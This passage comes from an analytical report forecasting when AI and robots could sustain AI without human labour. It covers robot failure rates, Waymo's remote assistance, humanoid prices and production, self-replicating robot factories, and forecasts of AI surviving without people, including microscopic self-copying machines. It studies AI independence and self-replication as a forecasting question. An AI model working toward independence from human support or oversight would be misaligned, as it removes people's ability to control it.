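| The whole fleet once a year | 876,000 | 12.1 |

The starting point is optimistic because it comes from a team of three robots doing one easy task. Starting instead from one failure every 32 hours, the lower estimate for AgiBot's inspection line, would require 2.6 more doublings.

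Better hardware alone is unlikely to close this gap. Even if industrial arms average 50,000 hours between failures, 100 of them running continuously will break down 17 or 18 times a year, so machines would have to handle almost every breakdown. If each robot needs help once every 200 hours, 100 robots make 4,380 calls a year. If other robots and an AI supervisor handle 99% of those calls, people handle the other 44, and the gap shrinks from 12.1 doublings to 5.5. Teaching machines to rescue stuck robots may therefore narrow the gap more than years of work on stronger gearboxes.

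### The slow climb of driverless cars

Driverless cars have the longest public record of a machine going from mostly reliable to reliable. California makes companies report how often safety drivers take over from test cars because of a technical failure or another concern (California DMV, 2026). Waymo's test cars averaged 5,600 miles between takeovers in 2017 and 11,000 in 2018 (Robohub, *What do California disengagement reports tell us?*, 2019). By 2020 they averaged 29,945 miles (Crowe, *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, 2021). The distance between takeovers therefore doubled every 15 months on average from 2017 to 2020.

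Reported miles per disengagement then stopped rising. Consumer Watchdog calculates 19,234 for 2025. The cars probably did not get worse, since the count excludes driving with nobody at the wheel, which is now most of Waymo's driving. Companies also differ in what they report, which is why Robohub calls the statistic "messy".

Waymo's and Tesla's driverless cars still get help from people. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that the company had about 70 remote agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or one for every 43 cars. At the same ratio, 100 robots would need two or three people on duty day and night. When a situation is unclear, a Waymo car's software sends a question to an agent and can accept or reject the answer. Tesla's agents can also drive a car remotely at up to 10 miles an hour.

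Companies can easily hide this help. When US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven driverless car companies how often remote staff stepped in, all seven refused to answer, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. But Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports a figure from Waymo's filings with another Californian regulator. In the third quarter of 2026, its cars made 161,824 stops for remote assistance in 33.3 million miles. That is one every 206 miles, the same rate as in the previous quarter. If the cars average 15 miles an hour, which is a guess, each needs help about once every 14 hours of driving.

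Judging by these stops, Waymo's cars need people about 93 times as often as the disengagement figure for its test cars suggests. The two figures cover different fleets, but the gap equals 6.5 doublings, or eight years of progress at the 2017 to 2020 pace. A forecast for robots could be wrong by as much if it used a company's own definition of an intervention.

Waymo's cars nevertheless crash less often than human drivers, according to a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*). TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 crashes per million miles for the cars and 4.06 for people. A machine can therefore do a job better than people and still depend on them, partly because it can stop and request help when it is unsure. Expanding to new places also keeps exposing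 the cars to situations they aren't prepared for. They still encounter these in Waymo's 15 US cities, and the company took them off freeways for more than two months in 2026, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026).

At Waymo's early pace of 15 months per doubling, the 12.1 doublings that 100 robots need would take about 15 years. The failure rate of Xiaomi's robots fell from 9.8% to 2% in four months, and at that pace the same 12.1 doublings would take less than two years. Xiaomi's pace is very unlikely to last, because it comes from the first months of work on one task, when there are still common mistakes to fix. But robots may improve faster than Waymo's cars did, for three reasons. A robot in an empty hall can usually stop and wait, whereas a car at speed can kill a stranger. The hall's owner can also move an awkward cable or widen a door,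 while Waymo has to use city streets largely as they are. Finally, AI is far better than it was in 2017, and an AI model could give much of the advice that remote agents give now. That advice would have to be reliable. Federal investigators found that a Waymo car illegally passed a stopped school bus after relying on wrong information from a remote agent.

In other respects the comparison overstates how long maintenance robots could run without help. Driving is one skill, and a car that does it well touches only the road. A maintenance robot has to push, pull and twist things all day, which wears out its hands and sometimes breaks what it is holding. People also charge, clean and repair Waymo's cars at depots, and the counts of disengagements and remote stops leave out that work.

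## Robot prices and production volumes

Robots that wear out quickly can still maintain a site if replacements are cheap and plentiful. Prices have fallen a long way since 2023, and humanoid production is growing very fast, though from almost nothing.

### What robots cost

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates how many robots of each type were made worldwide in 2025 and how fast output had grown since 2022. The table adds current prices. Those for arms and wheeled robots are rough because they depend heavily on size and load.

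| Type | Price | Made in 2025 | Output doubles every |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | From under $5,000 to over $130,000 | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | From $1,600 | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Arms | About $10,000 to $100,000 | 570,000 | 8 years |
| Wheeled robots | A few hundred dollars (vacuum cleaner) to tens of thousands (warehouse robot) | 33 million | 3.5 years |

Unitree, a company in Hangzhou, sells some of the cheapest humanoids. Its R1 Air starts at about $4,300 and its G1 at about $12,000, while comparable foreign models cost $30,000 to over $130,000, according to Yicai Global's *Unitree Robotics Files for USD608 Million IPO in Shanghai*. Both Unitree models are about as tall as a child. The basic versions can walk, dance and carry a camera, but they have no working fingers, so they can't plug in a cable. Versions with hands cost much more.

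Unitree's accounts also show roughly what its humanoids cost to make. Gasgoo's *Unitree Robotics IPO Reaches Key Milestone* gives sales and average prices for 2023 and 2024. The 2025 price is calculated by dividing humanoid revenue of 868 million yuan, reported in Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026), by about 5,200 sales. Zheng's *宇树科技IPO路演 募资近半投向“大脑”研发* (2026) gives the gross margin, the share of the price left after paying to make the robot.

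| Year | Humanoids sold | Average price | Gross margin | Cost to make one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5 | 600,000 yuan | 88% | 74,000 yuan |
| 2024 | 410 | 261,000 yuan | 69% | 80,000 yuan |
| 2025 | 5,200 | 166,000 yuan ($24,000) | 63% | 61,000 yuan ($8,800) |

The average price of Unitree's robots fell by 72% in two years, but the average cost of making one fell by only 17%, so most of the price drop came from Unitree accepting a smaller profit on each robot. Unitree cut prices to win market share, according to CnTechPost's *Unitree plans $610 million China IPO amid humanoid robot boom* (2026). It also switched to smaller models, so the cost of making the same robot may have fallen by less than 17%.

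Unitree's gross margin across all products fell from 58% in the first quarter of 2026 to 51% in the third, according to Z Finance's *宇树上市首份季报* (2026). Unitree had warned in its prospectus that weaker demand for rented robots could set off a price war. Margins can shrink only so far, so prices can't keep falling at this rate unless robots become much cheaper to make.

The figures for four-legged robots are more encouraging. Unitree's average price fell from 38,600 yuan in 2022 to about 27,000 in the first nine months of 2025, judging by its revenue. Its margin on them rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2025, which the company attributes to better production methods and lower purchasing costs. It makes many of its own motors and gearboxes. Building the same robot arm costs about 2.2 times as much in the United States as in China, according to SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy*.

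Joints account for 40 to 60% of the cost of a humanoid's parts, according to humanoid.guide's *The Humanoid Actuation Report* (2026). An arm joint typically has a gear ratio between 50:1 and 160:1, so the motor turns 50 to 160 times for each turn of the joint, which lets a small motor move the arm with force and precision. Legs use ratios of only 5:1 to 10:1, so that the shock of a footstep can push the motor backwards instead of breaking the gears. The motors for a hand are often in the forearm and pull the fingers with tendons. A hand needs many small motors, so a dexterous humanoid will probably always cost much more than one that only walks.

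### Learning curves

Products usually get cheaper as manufacturers gain experience. A *learning curve* assumes that the cost falls by a fixed percentage, *f*, each time the total number ever made doubles:

cost after *n* doublings = starting cost × (1 − *f*)^*n*

If *f* is 20%, a $20,000 robot costs $16,000 after one doubling and $10,240 after three. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, collects estimates for other industries. In the American economy as a whole, costs halve after about three doublings, a fall of 21% per doubling. In hardware industries, they halve after between one and two and a half doublings. For robots, the investment firm ARK Invest estimates that costs halve after one doubling, but has not published its data.

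In 2025, the total number of humanoids Unitree had sold rose from 415 to 5,632, or 3.8 doublings, while the production cost per robot fell by 24%. At that rate, about 7% per doubling, halving the cost would take nearly ten doublings. One company's results over one year, with a changing mix of models, are weak evidence, but they are a reason not to assume that the cost will halve with every doubling.

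On the same curve, the yearly fall in price depends heavily on how fast total output grows. If the number of humanoids ever made doubles every seven months and *f* is 20%, the cost falls by about a third a year. Total output of robot arms, a mature product, grows more slowly. If manufacturers have made six million so far, which is a guess, the next doubling will take about ten years at the present rate, and the same *f* lowers the cost by only 2% a year.

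### What an hour of robot work costs

A $20,000 robot that works for 5,000 hours before it is scrap costs $4 an hour. If it lasts only 1,000 hours, it costs $20 an hour, about as much as an American manual worker who earns $40,000 a year. Doubling a robot's life therefore saves as much per hour as halving its price. Upkeep and speed also matter:

cost per hour of human work replaced = (price ÷ hours it lasts + upkeep per hour) ÷ speed relative to a person

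If the 5,000-hour robot needs a $500 part every 200 hours, parts add $2.50 an hour. If it also works at a quarter of a person's speed, replacing one hour of human work costs $26. Halving the robot's price would lower this to $18, and doubling its speed would lower it to $13. Employers who find humanoids too expensive today may therefore gain more from better software than from cheaper robots.

Even if an unattended site can afford the robots, somebody has to make them. A job that never stops would use up nearly nine robots a year if each lasted 1,000 hours.

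### How fast production could grow

Denain and Rivière asked what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and demand became almost unlimited, assuming that people would still run the factories. If the trend from 2022 to 2025 continued, companies would make about 75 million humanoids in 2031. Denain and Rivière don't trust that figure, because growing from a few hundred robots to a few thousand is easy, and most buyers so far have wanted humanoids for research or publicity. They consider the slower trend for four-legged robots more reliable, because customers use those for inspection and security.

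They then looked at how sudden demand had affected other industries. American production of fighter planes grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Growth in worldwide production of small attack drones rose only from 1.11-fold to 1.32-fold a year after the invasion of Ukraine. In the cases most like robotics, the yearly growth factor was multiplied by 1.4 to 2.2. The output of four-legged robots already grows about 2.3-fold a year, so a similar shock would raise that to between 3.2-fold and 5-fold, and output would double every five to seven months.

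Tesla's Shanghai plant went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months, and Denain and Rivière think a robot factory in China could take six to nine months if cost were not a constraint. In the West, a new plant usually takes two years or more, but converting a car factory takes six to ten months.

Making ten million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Denain and Rivière estimate that 40,000 people could build the factories and 40,000 to 120,000 could run them. The estimate for running them may be too low. Agility Robotics, an American humanoid maker, plans to employ 500 people in a 70,000-square-foot plant, and at that density the 20 factories would need nearly 800,000 workers. China alone could easily supply that many. None of these figures includes the people who make the parts.

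Most parts are not a constraint either. The world makes seven billion cameras a year, for example, and a million humanoids would need less than a thousandth of them. The tightest supply is of *precision reducers*, the gearboxes that turn a motor's speed into force. Denain and Rivière assume that a humanoid needs six planetary gearboxes, mostly in load-bearing joints such as the thighs, and four cycloidal ones, which are common in elbows. The world makes about three million of the first kind and two million of the other:

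3 million ÷ 6 = 2 million ÷ 4 = 500,000 humanoids a year

log₂(500,000 ÷ 16,000) ≈ 5 doublings above output in 2025

This is an upper limit, since other machines also need gearboxes. Industrial arms alone use about 3.4 million precision gearboxes of all kinds a year, assuming six joints per arm. A humanoid with very dexterous hands could need three times as many as Denain and Rivière assume. But gearboxes are far easier to make than chips, because manufacturers work to thousandths of a millimetre and don't need clean rooms. Chinese firms are also expanding quickly. Denain and Rivière expect output to double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 even without a surge in demand, and think it could grow 10- to 30-fold if demand does surge.

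The table gives their estimates of yearly output at the end of 2030, if the surge comes at the end of 2027.

| Type | Clearly achievable | Plausible | Close to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5 to 3 million | 5 to 10 million | 15 million |
| Four-legged robots | 2 to 5 million | 8 to 15 million | 20 million |
| Drones | 100 to 200 million | 300 to 500 million | 1 billion |

Denain and Rivière count only the gearboxes in new robots, but repairs would use them too. In the earlier example of 100 robots that each break down every 200 hours, the fleet used 2,190 actuators a year, or about 22 per robot. At that rate, fewer than 800,000 robots would use up all 17 million precision reducers the world makes in a year. Unless humanoids become much more durable, spare parts could limit the size of the fleet before factory space does.

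### Output in 2026

Humanoid output has kept growing fast, though the exact rate is uncertain. For the first half of 2026, the market research firm Smart Analytics Global counted 19,100 humanoids shipped, and Counterpoint Research counted more than 22,000 (ChinaTechNews, *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China*, 2026). A third firm, IDC, counted nearly 25,000, over five times as many as a year earlier (TechNode, *China accounts for 77.9% of global humanoid robot shipments in H1*, 2026). A Chinese industry committee claimed more than 40,000 for China alone (Tao and Zhang, *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, 2026). The highest count is about twice the lowest, a difference equal to roughly half a year of growth.

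Counterpoint expects more than 50,000 humanoid robots to ship in 2026, according to Yicai's *机构：2026年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近300%* (2026). Compared with Epoch's figure for 2025, that means output is doubling about every seven months, slightly slower than before. From 50,000 a year, output would have to double only 3.3 times to use up the present supply of gearboxes. That would happen in early 2028 if output doubled every six months, or at the end of 2028 if it doubled every nine. IDC's forecast of more than 750,000 humanoids in 2030 is more cautious, since output would only have to double about once a year.

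Forecasts of humanoid robot production can change quickly. *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026) reports that in mid-2026 Morgan Stanley raised its estimate of China's output for the year from 28,000 to 50,000 robots. Tesla gave investors no production figure for its Optimus humanoid in July. *The Humanoid Robot Reality Check* (Interesting Engineering, 2026) quotes Elon Musk calling Optimus "the hardest product to scale manufacturing that we've ever made".

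Few of the new humanoids do productive work. Counterpoint found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection and research, about 13% to manufacturing and 5% to warehousing. Factories and warehouses received only about 4,000 in those six months. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, says companies are still trying humanoids out, and that cost, technology and acceptance limit wider use (Hu (2026), in *增收不增利，宇树科技第三季度净利润环比下降49.55%*). If buyers lose interest before the robots become useful, output could stop growing long before a gearbox shortage limits it.

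### When robots build the robots

Epoch's estimates mostly leave out robots that help build more robots. Davidson and Hadshar examined this feedback in their note and described three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers through cameras and earpieces. Better-instructed workers might produce twice as much, better-run firms three times as much, and former office workers might double the manual workforce. Together these one-time gains would raise physical output roughly tenfold. In the second stage, robots replace the workers and build more robots and factories. In the third, extremely small machines assemble things from molecules.

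Forethought uses two methods to estimate how quickly robots would first double their own number in the second stage. One compares what factories produce with what they are worth. American manufacturers owned $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment in 2022 and added $2.6 trillion of value:

5.4 ÷ 2.6 ≈ 2.1 years to produce their own worth

Davidson and Hadshar think that good AI management could make this two to four times as fast, so they settle on a year or less.

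The other method is to estimate how long a humanoid would take to earn back its price. A manual worker in the United States earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works day and night, and twice as well as the average person, would do six times as much work, worth $240,000 a year. If the robot costs $100,000, it pays for itself in five months. New factories and hurried construction would raise this to between one and two years, and cheap AI labour in design and management would lower it to about one year.

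Both methods are crude. The $5.4 trillion figure for American factories covers those that make bread and medicines as well as machines, but it excludes the mines and power stations that supply them. Binder's model of the whole economy includes these and gives similar doubling times of 9 to 26 months, so the result does not depend on this omission. Neither method allows for robots that wear out early. A $100,000 robot that earns $240,000 a year has to work for about 3,650 hours to pay for itself. If robots last only 1,000 hours, each earns about $27,000, which is too little to replace it, so the number of robots falls.

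Davidson and Hadshar expect growth to accelerate because experience makes robots cheaper to build. They think the cost will halve after every one to five doublings, and each time it does, the same amount of work will produce twice as many robots. The table shows how long the number of robots would take to grow about a thousandfold if the first doubling took a year and the doubling time halved each time the cost did.

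| Doublings needed to halve the cost | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| 1 (ARK Invest's estimate for robots) | 2 years |
| 3 (the whole economy) | 5.4 years |
| 5 | 7.5 years |
| 10 (Unitree's humanoids in 2025) | 10 years |

The learning curve therefore matters as much as the length of the first doubling. Davidson and Hadshar think the number of robots could eventually double in days or weeks, because rat populations can double in about six weeks and fruit fly populations in days. *When will AI transform the physical world?*, by Davidson and MacAskill, also discusses weekly doublings. But animals eat food that already exists. A factory that runs on solar power can't copy itself faster than its panels recover the energy used to make them, which takes roughly a year with present panels. Much better technology could shorten that, so this is an objection only to very fast doubling at the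 start.

A reader of the discussion between Davidson and MacAskill objected that the bottleneck in manufacturing has always been tooling and supply chains, not design. Davidson and Hadshar similarly concede that if one necessary kind of equipment gets cheaper more slowly than robots do, it could hold everything else back. ASML's lithography machines are an obvious candidate. The estimates also assume that AI can already control robots as well as people control their bodies, so they don't include the time needed to reach that point.

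### How many robots a site would need

The data centre with 37 hands-on repairs a day needs about 74 hours of human work to do them. If robots take four times as long and work 20 hours a day, 15 robots could do the repairs. Doubling that to cover the power equipment, the cooling and the building, then tripling the result to allow for breakdowns and spares, gives 90 robots. The multipliers are guesses, but 100 robots seems generous for a site of this size.

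A robot factory would need more robots than a data centre. Agility plans for a staff of 500 to make 10,000 humanoids a year, which works out at about 90 hours of work per robot. Denain and Rivière think the real output will be nearer 6,000, which would mean 150 hours per robot. If a factory matched Figure's rate of one humanoid an hour, and robots again took four times as long as people, it would need about 430 to 720 robots. It could build that many in 18 to 30 days if it kept receiving parts.

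| What the robots maintain | Robots needed | Time to make them at 50,000 a year |
|---|---|---|
| One 150-megawatt data centre | 100 | Less than a day |
| One robot factory | 430 to 720 | 3 to 5 days |
| All the world's data centres | About 33,000 | 8 months |
| The whole supply chain behind AI | 10 million or more | 200 years |

The third row applies the same ratio to all data centres, which draw about 50 gigawatts on average. The last row uses the low end of Cotra's guess that tens of millions of people keep today's AI systems running, and assumes one robot per person.

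Neither price nor production volume is close to limiting the use of robots for site upkeep. A hundred robots at $24,000 each cost $2.4 million, less than a thousandth of the cost of building the site. Even if they lasted only 1,000 hours, replacing them would cost about $18 million a year, under a quarter of the electricity bill. An operator could afford this today. The nearest limit is skill, because no robot on sale can do all the repairs, including repairs to other robots. Even if better software removed that limit next year, most of the humanoids already sold would be too small or have the wrong hands. Arms on wheeled bases would probably be used first, because manufacturers already make both parts in large numbers.

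Production volume becomes a serious limit for self-sufficient AI. Ten million robots a year is about 7.6 doublings above 2026 output and at the top of Epoch's plausible range for 2030. If each robot lasted 5,000 hours, a fleet of ten million working 20 hours a day would need 14.6 million replacements a year, which is above that range. If each lasted 20,000 hours, the fleet would need 3.7 million a year, about 11 million fewer. That difference is more than 200 times the number of robots the world now makes in a year.

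## Forecasts of when AI could do without human labour

Factories will make ten million robots a year only if robots become useful enough to sell in such numbers. Forecasters disagree by decades about when AI and robots could do all the work that AI depends on, partly because they are forecasting different milestones. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, warns that changing the definition of "powerful AI" can easily double or triple a median forecast when the dates are only a few years away. For example, a forecaster could expect AI to run its own research in 2027 and still expect people to be maintaining its power stations in 2050.

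### Ten years or fifty

In January 2026, Cotra wrote in Planned Obsolescence that self-sufficient AI might exist within five years and was more likely than not within ten. She thinks that if a plague killed everyone in early 2036, the machines could probably survive and grow for centuries. In a later discussion with Cotra, Lee put the chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years at less than 10%. His median forecast is 50 years, or about 2076, and he gives a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Both forecasts are personal judgements. Cotra reasons mainly from the pace of AI progress, and Lee from years of reporting on self-driving cars and delivery robots.

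Lee thinks it would take 10 to 20 years to go from a prototype with human-like abilities to 100 million or a billion cheap, repairable robots. The production figures give a similar answer. If companies make 50,000 humanoids in 2026 and double their output every year, the total made after *n* years is

50,000 × (2^*n* − 1)

which passes 100 million in 2036 and a billion in 2040, ignoring robots that wear out. So mass production explains little of the gap between the two forecasts. The other 30 to 40 years of Lee's median have to cover the wait for a robot worth copying, along with problems that more robots wouldn't solve, such as the unwritten know-how in chip plants. Cotra suspects that today's robots mainly lack brains, in which case the clock is already running.

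Her six milestones apply adequacy, parity and supremacy first to AI research and then to AI production. In April 2026 she thought AI was not yet adequate at research. She expected that teams of agents working without people would get badly stuck and stop making progress within weeks, though she wouldn't have been totally shocked to be wrong. She expected research adequacy within a couple of years, parity roughly two years later, and supremacy within a year of that, by about 2031. These systems would learn physical skills from far less data than today's systems need. According to Planned Obsolescence, reaching the three production milestones would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to operate.

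Self-sufficiency falls between production adequacy and production supremacy. Combined with her January forecast, these intervals imply a gap of about five years between AI that gains nothing from human researchers and AI that needs no human labour. Lee allows two to four times as long just for building the robots.

In March, Cotra said the software forecasts she had made seven weeks earlier were much too conservative, though the latest time horizon is still below her revised guess. If one-year forecasts can be too low and then too high for a quantity with years of data, a ten-year forecast about robots could easily be wrong by many years in either direction.

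### Automated research, perhaps next year

The earliest dates come from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast two milestones in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*. A company has a "Superhuman AI Researcher" when it would rather fire all its human researchers and keep its AI than have the world's best human team without AI. This is close to what Cotra calls research parity. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" beats the best human experts at virtually all mental tasks, and so could do all white-collar work. All the forecasters think the first will probably arrive in 2027, and they give the second a 35 to 65% chance of arriving before 2028, assuming nobody deliberately slows down.

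Most of their methods extend a recent trend until it reaches the milestone.

| What the forecasters extended | Date for a Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing which experiments to run | July or September 2027 |
| Staff estimates of how much AI speeds them up | Mid-2028 |
| How much of Anthropic's research work AI does | Late 2027 |
| The research speed-up that comes with each ECI point | July or December 2027 |
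| A full model, keeping only simulations that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of the methods rely on Anthropic's reports about itself or on METR's study of Anthropic. The full model also has a poor recent record. Less than three months earlier, even its most aggressive version assigned a probability below 4% to a speed-up as large as the one Lifland and colleagues now infer from METR's study.

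A simpler calculation from August shows how sensitive such dates are. The AI Futures Project took the factor by which AI speeds up programming, subtracted one, and assumed that the remainder doubles at a steady rate. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, estimated that AI was making programmers twice as fast and that the remainder was doubling every five months. He thought a company would rather fire its programmers than stop using AI for coding once the factor reached 20:

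log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 4.2 doublings

4.2 × 5 ≈ 21 months

This gives May 2028. If AI was making programmers only 1.2 times as fast in August, the top of the range METR had measured, the same calculation gives May 2029.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, also thinks METR's study points to much earlier dates. She argues that doubling the pace of AI progress takes far more than a doubling of researchers' productivity. Computing power also contributes to progress, so software must be improving two to three times as fast. Software improvements in turn depend on both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour must have become four to nine times as productive (the square of two to three). She raises this to about ten because good ideas get scarcer as researchers use them up. If faster progress speeds up AI research further,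 a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. But Kwa's central estimate was that productivity had risen only about 2.5 times. The extrapolated date deserves little weight when estimates of current productivity differ this much.

Others think 2027 is too early. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher that year somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Patel (2026) reports in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* that the researcher Ege Erdil gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo gives more than 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040.

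None of the AI Futures Project's milestones requires a robot. Its model also leaves out the automation of hardware research and chip production, and its forecasts assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*, does include physical work. In it, machines do most of the economy's work by about 2029, and AI can survive without people as early as 2030, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. That article answers "Sort of no" to the question of whether its authors really expected things to move this fast. In August 2026, the group estimated that AI progress was going 70 to 90% as fast as in the scenario. If progress has run at 75% of the scenario's pace since its publication in April 2025 and continues at that rate, the 2030 date would become 2031 or 2032, but robotics could easily progress more slowly than AI in general.

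*A 2032 Takeoff Story* describes a slower scenario. Between 2028 and 2030, household robots become about as reliable and widely adopted as Waymo's robotaxis were in 2025. Robots take on several basic physical jobs between 2030 and 2032.

### A survey and a list of 21 technologies

A 2023 survey of AI academics gave later dates, which depended heavily on the wording. The median date was 2047 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2116 for machines that could do every occupation, according to AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). Since occupations consist of tasks, the two dates should have been close.

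Denain and Rivière, together with Metaculus, a website that combines many people's forecasts, released a set of narrower questions on the future of robotics, which are easier to check. Their study gives no date for robots that can do most manual work because it assumes that such robots arrive.

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), Hiroshi Yamakawa of the University of Tokyo lists 21 technologies that machines would need to maintain themselves, including self-repair, spare parts, energy, sensing and self-replication. He asked versions of ChatGPT and Gemini to rate the difficulty of each on a scale from 1 (solvable within a few years) to 5 (possibly more than a century away). They gave separate ratings for AI with human help on site, with remote help, and with no help on Earth or in space. He concluded that AI would probably need more than 100 years to become independent without human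 support.

The list is more useful than the date, because the language models only picked numbers on a scale that converted them into years. Their judgement is also old, since the first run used a 2023 version of ChatGPT with no information from after September 2021. Three of the 21 technologies concern ethics, and the models rated some of these among the hardest, although a machine can replace a pump without them. In four of the five runs, the models rated the technologies as harder when there was less human help. The other run, the second with Gemini, reversed this order, and most technologies looked achievable in space within a few decades. Yamakawa warns against trusting the predictions much.

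| Forecast | Milestone | Date | How produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | AI replaces a company's researchers | Probably 2027 | Extrapolation, model and judgement |
| *AI 2027* | AI can survive without people | As early as 2030 | Scenario |
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | More likely than not by 2036 | Judgement |
| Erdil | Full automation | Median 2040 | Judgement |
| AI academics surveyed in 2023 | AI does every task, or every occupation | Median 2047 or 2116 | Judgement of a group |
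| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median about 2076 | Judgement |
| Yamakawa | 21 technologies without human help | After 2124 | Language models' ratings |

### The assumption behind the spread

Cotra and Lee are forecasting the same thing, so different definitions can't explain the 40-year gap between their forecasts. Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary mental abilities within ten years. The main question is what happens to robots, factories and mines after that.

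*Takeoff speeds rule everything around me* (Cotra, 2026) suggests measuring how much AI speeds up fields such as batteries, materials and robotics against their average pace of progress over the past 20 years. The measure is how many years of progress at that pace these fields make in each calendar year once AI can do all their intellectual work. On one view, AI becomes vastly superhuman within months and then needs only days, weeks or months to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On a slower view, AI has to automate its physical supply chain before advances strongly speed up further advances, which takes years. Sceptics expect research to go modestly faster, or think that AI will only keep progress from slowing down.

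Suppose that self-sufficient AI is 50 years of ordinary progress away, as Lee's median suggests, and that AI automates the intellectual work at the end of 2031. Five years of progress have then happened, and 45 remain. If physical fields then move *k* times as fast as before, the total wait from the end of 2026 is

5 + 45 ÷ *k* years

The last column makes the same calculation for automation at the end of 2027.

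| Years of progress per calendar year (*k*) | Automated science in 2031 | Automated science in 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2076 | 2076 |
| 2 | 2054 | 2052 |
| 5 | 2040 | 2037 |
| 10 | 2036 | 2032 |

If the work goes ten times faster (*k* = 10), Lee's 50 years of work end at Cotra's date. Automating science four years earlier always brings self-sufficiency forward by less than four years, while raising *k* from 1 to 10 brings it forward by four decades. The news from Anthropic and METR in late 2026 is therefore much less relevant to self-sufficient AI than to automated research. It would be more relevant to self-sufficiency if it also included evidence that smarter AI speeds up work on hardware.

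Applying a single *k* to all the work is too simple, because some of it can't go faster however clever the planner is. Suppose five of the remaining 45 years are wear tests and construction that can't be sped up. If science is automated in 2031 and everything else then goes ten times faster, the date moves from 2036 to the end of 2040.

Nobody has measured *k*, because AI doesn't yet do all the thinking in any physical field. Waymo's cars and Starship's delivery robots already work but have spread slowly, which is evidence that *k* is low. But people, rather than AI, planned both expansions, and Lee suspects that Starship grew slowly partly because its profits were low. A company that could sell every AI chip it made would have a stronger incentive to expand quickly, though its smaller suppliers might not.

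### Routes without humanoids

All the production estimates assume robots made of metal and plastic, but Cotra thinks AI might skip them. In her example, superintelligent systems in a data centre direct people and robots in biological research until they have developed small, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In the long run, she imagines AI running inside microscopic machines that resemble bacteria, use common elements such as carbon and oxygen, and replicate within hours.

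Bacteria show that such replication is physically possible. A bacterium makes all its own parts from simple chemicals, so it has none of the robot factory's trouble with bearings and chips. Going from one cell, which weighs about a trillionth of a gram, to a tonne takes

log₂(10⁶ grams ÷ 10⁻¹² grams) ≈ 60 doublings

Sixty doublings at three hours each would take seven and a half days if food and cooling were unlimited. Binder's machine economy takes 9 to 26 months to double once.

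But a tonne of bacteria can't run an AI model or repair a power line. Someone would have to design cells or tiny machines that compute, or that build and power something that does, and no existing organism is close to doing either. Designing them would require laboratory experiments, which take time and would at first need people or robots to carry them out. Lee accepts that a sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a way, but thinks developing such a different technology could take decades.

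Cotra says it is hard to assign this route a very low probability, because that requires confidence about what systems far more intelligent than any person could invent, and how fast. She doesn't claim that the route is likely. Her argument is a good reason to keep some probability on early dates, but it doesn't imply a particular date. AI could also take this route without any rise in humanoid sales, so robot statistics are only limited evidence.

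### What would change their minds

Clara Collier asked Cotra and Lee what they would watch over the next two to three years, and their answers about the robot route overlapped a good deal.

| Sign | Who named it | What has happened since June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More humanoids | Both | Counts for the first half of the year ran from 19,100 to over 40,000; output is doubling about every seven months |
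| Better general robot skills | Both | Google released its first whole-body model in July; its new planner completed 60% of tasks, up from 49% |
| Better hands | Cotra | Google's humanoid unscrewed 92% of light bulbs but screwed in only 36%; there is still no yearly measure |
| Lower cost | Lee | Unitree's gross margin fell to 51% in the third quarter, so buyers are gaining partly at its expense |
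| Easier repair | Lee | A Figure robot walked for nine days in October, but makers don't publish repair hours |
| Humanoids replacing simpler machines | Lee | About 4,000 went to factories and warehouses in the first half of 2026, against 570,000 robot arms made in 2025 |
| Automation of AI's supply chain | Cotra | Meta's cabling robots were still slower than technicians in August; Samsung plans maintenance robots for its chip plants from 2028 |
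| Fewer people needed to sustain AI | Cotra | Nobody seems to have published a count |

Cotra said she would expect the robot route to take longer if general skills stagnated, but they clearly have not. Lee said that a rapid rise in the number of humanoids, even mediocre ones, would be a sign that he was wrong, because cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could still do most tasks if people redesigned other machines to suit them. The number is rising rapidly, but few of the new humanoids do productive work. Robots that dance are not evidence that robots can do most tasks, so the number in factories and warehouses, 4,000, is a better figure to watch than total output.

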